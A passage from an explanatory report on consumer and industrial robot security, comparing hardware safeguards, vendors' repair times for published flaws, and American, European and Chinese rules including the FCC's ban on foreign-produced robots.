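| A visible sign of remote control | Lights show whether the motors are on | A second operator could watch through a Vision 60 unnoticed | An extra light and circuit, which people may learn to ignore |
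| Limits in separate hardware | Clutches limit the force in most arm joints | Root access could turn off a G1's collision detection | Extra parts, and limits that an update can't adjust |

Unique keys protect a fleet only if nobody can calculate one robot's key from another's. In its first security notice after Makris's report, Yarbo (2026) planned to derive each robot's password from that robot's identity. The company would not have to store thousands of passwords, but anyone who learned the secret used in the calculation could reproduce them all. The secret has to stay on a well-protected server and never appear in the robot or the app.

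Signed updates make the maker's signing key extremely valuable. Boston Dynamics keeps its keys in tamper-resistant hardware and does not give them to suppliers. Signing also conflicts with how universities use robots, since they buy them so they can change the software. A maker could let a laboratory install its own programs on a separate computer, as the education version of the G1 does, and accept only signed software on the computer that controls movement.

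Boston Dynamics staff can log in to a Spot remotely for repairs. The company promises to give notice and get consent, and its key system records which employee accessed which robot. But consent is a company rule, and the white paper doesn't describe any switch on the robot that enforces it. An owner who wants more certainty can block the support port on the network, and the robot will still work normally. Kohlmann's proposal for Yarbo would be stricter, because a setup program would stay dormant until the owner started it, then install a temporary tunnel for one use.

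An indicator of remote control would help most if the robot's main computer couldn't switch it off. A small separate circuit could light a lamp whenever movement commands arrive from outside the robot. The lamp would light for the owner as well as for a stranger, but a guard who saw it lit at night would know to ask who was controlling the robot.

Husarion's Lynx, a wheeled robot, has a separate safety circuit. An emergency unit stops the motors when it loses contact with the main computer and keeps them stopped. A physical switch, which an intruder can't flip remotely, determines whether software may change the stop state. The arrangement suits a wheeled robot, which stays upright without power, much better than it would a humanoid.

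Slowing Sabouri's 50-kilogram robot from 3 metres per second to 1 would reduce its kinetic energy from 225 joules to 25, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. On a wheeled robot, a simple separate circuit could enforce a speed limit by restricting how fast the motors turn. This is harder on a legged robot, which sometimes has to swing a leg quickly to avoid falling, so the same restriction could make it fall more often.

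Force is easier to limit mechanically. The clutches in Spot's arm slip when the load is too high, even if the software commands more force. The joint that opens and closes the gripper has only a software limit, and the robot's obstacle avoidance does not cover the arm. An article from the Oxford Martin School proposes zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, enforced independently of its AI. Such a system would need its own circuit and its own trusted sensors, making it far more expensive than a clutch.

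Spot's protections look much stronger than those of the other robots, but this comparison relies on its maker's own documents. The white paper describes release 4.0, and Boston Dynamics was on 5.1 by January 2026, according to The Robot Report. The paper is fairly candid about Spot's limits. It does not promise that the robot can withstand a thief with unlimited time, and it states that attached accessories have no firewall between them. Boston Dynamics also has a programme for outsiders to report flaws. None of this replaces an independent attempt to break in. DJI's Romo has three security certificates, yet Azdoufal still received other people's data from its servers.

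### Why some repairs take days and others months

A company can revoke a cloud permission for the whole fleet at once, because the new rule applies to the next request from any robot or app.

Engineers must test a firmware repair on every robot model, because a mistake could make a robot fall or stop it from starting. Companies often release updates in waves, so that a faulty one doesn't disable the whole fleet. Each robot then has to be switched on, charged and connected, and some can't install the update until the owner approves it. An administrator has to upload Spot's updates, which aren't delivered over the air. This gives the owner more control, but a busy owner can postpone the update.

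Yarbo needed both kinds of repair. It disabled the tunnels and reset the shared root password within a day of Makris's report. Giving every robot its own password required new firmware, which had reached the first 1,000 machines when Kohlmann spoke to The Verge. In a second round of repairs, Yarbo restricted owners to their own robots and replaced the shared broker login with a certificate for each machine. These changes required new versions of the firmware and the app.

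After such a change, robots that haven't updated still depend on the old shared login. They lose their cloud service if the maker cancels it immediately, but intruders can keep using it for as long as it works. Yarbo's notice doesn't give a date for switching it off.

The repair times in the documented cases varied widely:

| Case | Where the repair was needed | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo, access between accounts | Cloud | About two weeks after DJI says it found the flaw |
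| Pudu service robots | Cloud | About two weeks after the first report |
| Yarbo, tunnels and shared password | Cloud and robots | Weeks after Makris contacted support, but one day after he published |
| Unitree G1, ownership check | Cloud | About two months |
| Shark vacuums | Cloud | 141 days |
| Unitree Go1, management key | Cloud | 477 days after a public warning |
| Unitree, UniPwn | Firmware | Not repaired after 146 days |
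| Ghost Robotics Vision 60, July 2026 flaws | Robot and app | No repair announced after more than four months |

Even among cloud repairs, the time taken ranged from two weeks to almost 16 months, so technical difficulty can't explain most of the difference. Some companies, such as Pudu and Yarbo, had no working channel for security reports. According to DJI, more than 300 researchers had reported flaws through its reward programme, which had run for nearly a decade. Keller reports for the Swiss retailer Digitec that DJI answered Azdoufal and The Verge within 24 hours.

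A company's conduct can also improve. Unitree stopped answering the UniPwn researchers in 2025, but a year later Laflamme described working with it as close to ideal. Yarbo admitted that its first response to Makris had not reflected the seriousness of the problem. It also promised that owners who kept their robots offline while waiting for the update would keep their warranty. Without such a promise, an owner who fears losing support may leave a vulnerable machine connected.

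Publication seems to speed up repairs that a company can make centrally. Unitree withdrew the Go1 key two days after Makris and Finisterre published, Yarbo acted within one day, and SharkNinja finished its repair a week after tokay0's report appeared. After UniPwn was published, Unitree took up to nine days to promise a fix, and the firmware was still vulnerable more than two weeks after publication. These four cases are too few to establish a rule, and researchers tend to publish early when a company has already ignored them. Still, the cases suggest that researchers should be more cautious about releasing working attack code when the flaw is in firmware, because even a company that responds at once can't protect every robot that day.

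Owners need a public notice even when the maker repairs everything on its own servers. Without one, they won't know to change a Wi-Fi password that an intruder may have copied, or to look for a program left on the robot. A useful notice includes the affected and repaired versions, the dates when strangers could get in, and what the maker found in its logs. Yarbo's notice about its second round of repairs lists the repaired firmware and app versions but doesn't include a way for owners to check whether somebody had already used the tunnel.

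## What import bans and security rules would have prevented

Several robot makers added basic protections only after a researcher published a flaw in their products. A government can push makers to act earlier by banning some robots from the market or setting security requirements for all of them. The United States has mainly restricted robots based on where companies make them, while the European Union has written requirements that apply to every maker.

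### The American Covered List

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve nearly every device that emits radio waves before anyone can import or sell it in the United States. It keeps a Covered List of equipment that it may not approve because of a risk to national security. On 28 July 2026 it added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list. The law required this because a group of security agencies convened by the White House had decided that these robots were too risky. According to the notice from the FCC (2026), the agencies' two main concerns were that hostile actors could use data from robots "to remotely commandeer the robots" and that the United States depended on foreign supplies.

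Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) sets out the definition of an advanced robotic device. The robot must move on the ground, work at a distance from its operator, and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including any docking station. It must also have a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as movement or data collection. The definition covers humanoids, robot dogs and warehouse robots, as well as most robot vacuums and lawnmowers.

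The definition excludes cars, medical robots, fixed industrial arms and drones, which have their own entry on the list. The ban therefore doesn't cover Universal Robots' arms, even though a stranger on the same network could take over their controllers. It also doesn't seem to cover the HOBOT window cleaner, because that robot moves on glass.

A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is made in the United States and American components account for more than 65 percent of the cost of its parts. The threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) gives 70 percent, citing FCC guidance. Morgan Lewis adds that the underlying regulation generally waives the parts test for off-the-shelf goods. If that waiver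 applies here, a company could assemble a vacuum cleaner in Ohio from Chinese parts and sell it freely.

The ban applies only to new models. According to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026), owners can keep using their robots and shops can keep selling already-approved models. The ban does not stop federal agencies from buying foreign robots, though other procurement rules may.

Listing the robots would also have blocked changes to approved models, including security patches, so the FCC issued a waiver the same day to allow software repairs until at least 1 January 2029. The waiver doesn't cover hardware, and Unitree says only new hardware can fix the radio flaw in its G1. If the current G1 has FCC approval, shops can keep selling the flawed version, while the repaired one would need special permission.

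### Getting an exemption

That permission, called conditional approval, comes from the Department of War, the renamed US defence department. Companies have until 1 January 2028 to apply. They have to name every owner with at least 5 percent of the company, list the robot's components and where they come from, and identify who is responsible for software updates. They must submit a dated plan for moving production to the United States and report their progress every quarter.

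The Verge criticised the process for including no security questions, according to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters*. This is slightly too harsh, because who sends the updates affects who could take over the fleet. But the application requirements that Morgan Lewis lists don't include a test of whether a robot rejects commands from strangers, so a company could meet them all with a robot that has the same flaw as the Shark vacuums.

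On 9 September, the FCC (2026) announced the first approvals for robots, which covered four models from the Swedish company Husqvarna. These approvals have no end date, whereas approvals for routers expire. Schock (2026), relying on another German smart-home site, reports in *US-Saugroboter-Bann* that 13 makers had exemptions by 30 October, mostly for industrial and logistics robots. The only vacuum maker among them was Matic, from California. Roborock, Ecovacs and Shark were not on the list, but it is not publicly known whether they applied.

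In October, the FCC for the first time allowed hardware changes to a robot it had approved before the ban, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The permission went to the chipmaker Intel for foreign-made factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. This suggests that Unitree or one of its customers could at least ask for permission to replace the G1's radio.

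Another proposal could make security research harder. K&L Gates reports that the FCC has suggested letting a company import only 40 foreign robots for research and development without approval, down from 4,000. Forty is enough for a laboratory that wants to take one apart, but researchers who buy robots in ordinary shops, as tokay0 did with his Shark vacuums, would not find the banned models there.

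### The GUARD Act

Members of Congress have proposed narrower measures aimed at particular countries. In June, John Moolenaar, who had called the Go1's tunnel a breach of national security, introduced the *Guarding the U.S. against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act of 2026*, or GUARD Act, in the House. One Republican and one Democratic colleague joined him. The bill would give security agencies a year to assess humanoid and four-legged robots from countries of concern, such as China. If the agencies missed the deadline, the FCC would have to put all of these robots on the Covered List.

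The GUARD Act would cover some robots that the July ban does not, because the two treat control of the maker differently. If a Chinese company built humanoids in Texas from mostly American parts, the act would cover them but the July ban would not. The act would also cover control software and products from companies that license technology from a Chinese firm. It would not cover robot vacuums or yard robots, because they have no legs.

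Robbins (2026), testifying for the trade association AUVSI at a hearing on 22 July, urged Congress to pass the bill. On the same day, the House passed its annual defence bill, which contains a different proposal also called the GUARD Act. Cleary Trade Watch explains that this version would only stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries. It would not restrict private buyers or cover robot dogs. The defence bill had not reached final passage by August 2026.

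A Senate bill from Chuck Schumer and Tom Cotton would extend a similar restriction to the whole federal government, according to the Fox News opinion article *Could the next Chinese threat walk into your kitchen*. None of these purchasing rules would affect a robot in a private warehouse or home.

### Security duties in Europe

European law applies the same security duties to robots wherever they are made. Since 1 August 2025, the Radio Equipment Directive has required internet-connected radio devices to avoid harming networks and to protect personal data. The EN 18031 standards describe how makers can comply, through access controls, secure updates, and factory passwords that are either unique to each device or replaced at first use. Makers that follow the standards can generally certify their own products.

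The Cyber Resilience Act goes further and covers most products that contain software. From 11 December 2027, when its main duties begin, makers may not put a product on the market with a flaw they know an attacker could exploit. They will have to protect it against unauthorised access, provide security updates for at least five years unless people normally use the product for less time, and have a contact address for researchers. The law also covers cloud services that a product needs to perform its functions, which matters for robots because the gaps that exposed the Romo and Shark fleets were on servers. Fines for the most serious violations can reach 15 million euros or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

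One duty has been in force since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns that somebody is maliciously exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send them details within 72 hours, and tell affected users. This duty covers robots that people bought years ago, but the other duties cover older models only if the maker substantially changes them after December 2027.

### Chinese rules on reporting flaws

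Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, repair them promptly and tell affected users how to protect themselves. But the rules forbid anyone to share an unpublished flaw with a foreign organisation or person other than the maker. A researcher in Shanghai who found a way into Unitree's G1 robot could not warn a hospital in Munich that owned one until the flaw was published, though they could tell Unitree.

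The Decoder reports that the American determination mentions that some countries prohibit companies from disclosing flaws to customers. If this refers to China, it is too simple, since makers there must inform users. The two-day rule supports a related worry, that the Chinese government may learn about a flaw well before foreign owners do.

China has also begun to plan standards for humanoid robots. In early 2026, a committee under the industry ministry published a six-part framework that includes a section on safety and ethics. The framework lists standards for experts to write, so it doesn't by itself require makers to check who is commanding a robot.

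### Six cases, four kinds of rule

The table tests four rules on the documented cases. It assumes each rule was in force, and the maker obeyed it, before the robot went on sale. "Origin" means the American ban on foreign production. "Disclosure" means telling owners about remote access and known flaws.

| Case | Origin | Unique passwords and keys | Update support | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
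| Unitree Go1 tunnel | Prevents it in the US | Helps partly | Little effect | Lets owners refuse the tunnel |
| Unitree's Bluetooth flaws (UniPwn) | Prevents them in the US | Helps a lot | Shortens the danger | Warns owners |
| Yarbo yard robot | Prevents it in the US | Helps partly | Shortens the danger | Lets owners refuse the tunnel |
| DJI Romo | Prevents it in the US | No effect | Little effect | Warns owners |
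| Shark vacuums | Prevents it in the US for those made abroad | No effect | Might shorten the danger | Warns owners |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | No effect if it meets the parts test | Helps partly | Could force a repair | Warns owners |

The ban has the most entries that mention prevention, but only because it would have kept out the flawed robots entirely. It would also have kept out any robots without flaws, and it offers no protection outside the United States.

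Unique passwords and keys would have helped most against UniPwn, which relied on ones shared across the whole fleet. On the Yarbo, they would have closed the route to root access but not the gap in the message broker. On the Go1, a password rule would have covered the login to its small computer, but perhaps not the management key, which belonged to Unitree's account with an outside service.

Unique passwords would not have protected the Romo and the Shark vacuums, which account for almost all the robots that researchers counted, because the servers did not check authorisation. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to prevent unauthorised access covers this flaw, but a general duty works only if somebody tests for the specific failure. DJI began selling the Romo in Europe in October 2025, after the Radio Equipment Directive's security duties had taken effect, and the robot still had the flaw in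 January 2026. An explicit requirement to run the two-robot test on every cloud service would probably have prevented more exposure than any rule in the table.

A duty to provide updates shortens the period of danger only if it comes with a deadline. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to repair flaws "without delay" but doesn't set a number of days, so SharkNinja could argue that its 141 days included time to investigate. The ban on selling products with known exploitable flaws puts more pressure on makers because they lose money every day they can't sell. If the ban had applied in September 2025, Unitree could not have lawfully put more Go2s and G1s on the European market until it had repaired the Bluetooth flaws. It would also have had to stop supplying G1s that use the current radio.

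Europe's 24-hour reporting duty probably would not have applied in any of the six cases, because it requires reliable evidence of malicious exploitation, and researchers testing their own robots don't count. It would have applied to the 2024 hijackings of Ecovacs vacuums. Earlier disclosure would have been more useful for the Go1 and the Yarbo. If Unitree had been required to describe the tunnel in the manual and ask for consent, a university could have switched it off before anyone leaked a key.

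### The dispute over country of origin

Supporters of the ban argue that the danger goes beyond programming mistakes. A maker is authorized to change the software on its robots at any time, and a government might compel it to do so. Robert Little, a robotics adviser quoted by Demaitre (2026) in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports*, thinks the ban extends beyond individual companies because the Chinese government has authority over all companies operating in China. The Digital Progress Institute also cited foreign control over networked hardware in a statement that the FCC published with others welcoming the decision.

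A good argument against relying on technical rules alone is that an update a government forced on the maker would still carry a valid signature. No documented case shows this happening, but a government planning such an attack would have reason to wait for a crisis and a larger fleet of robots.

Critics reply that American companies make dangerous mistakes too. K&L Gates lists three incidents that the determination used as evidence, all involving Chinese makers: the Romo flaw, UniPwn and the Go1 tunnel. The Shark flaw, at an American company, exposed perhaps a hundred times as many robots as the Romo flaw, and tokay0 had published it two weeks before the agencies issued their determination. The Vision 60 and Aethon's hospital robots are further American examples. These cases show that buying from an American company doesn't keep intruders out of a robot, but they don't address the worry that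 a maker's own government might turn it against its customers.

The ban also leaves that worry in place for robots already sold, because the FCC's waiver deliberately lets Chinese makers keep updating them. The FCC accepted the risk of a hostile maker rather than cut off updates and leave owners with every flaw that strangers already knew about.

The dispute is also about trade. Evan Beard, who praised the ban as a major security measure, runs Standard Bots, an American robot manufacturer that had lobbied for such a step. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* supports the decision mainly on security grounds but also calls it industrial policy. An economic motive doesn't make the security argument false, but it helps explain why the exemption process requires hiring figures and factory floor space but no attempt to break into the robot.

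The economic benefits are uncertain too. Georg Stieler, another adviser quoted by Demaitre, warns that American start-ups and researchers will lose access to cheap new Chinese robots before comparable ones exist elsewhere. He points out that years of restrictions on DJI's drones have not produced a competitive American consumer brand. Rueben Scriven of the research firm Interact Analysis says most Chinese humanoid makers have not yet entered the American market. If he is right, the ban will at first keep out few humanoids that could be hijacked, though it may prevent a much larger fleet from building up.

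A rule based on who controls a robot's software would fit the supporters' argument better than one based on where the robot is made. The US Commerce Department already has such a rule for connected cars, covering technology with links to China or Russia. Sidley notes that the robot ban borrows from that rule's definitions but applies according to where a robot is produced, not whether it has links to those countries. So the ban blocks a new German or Japanese robot until the Pentagon approves it, while a robot assembled in the United States from mostly American parts can go on sale even if a company in China writes its software and sends its updates.
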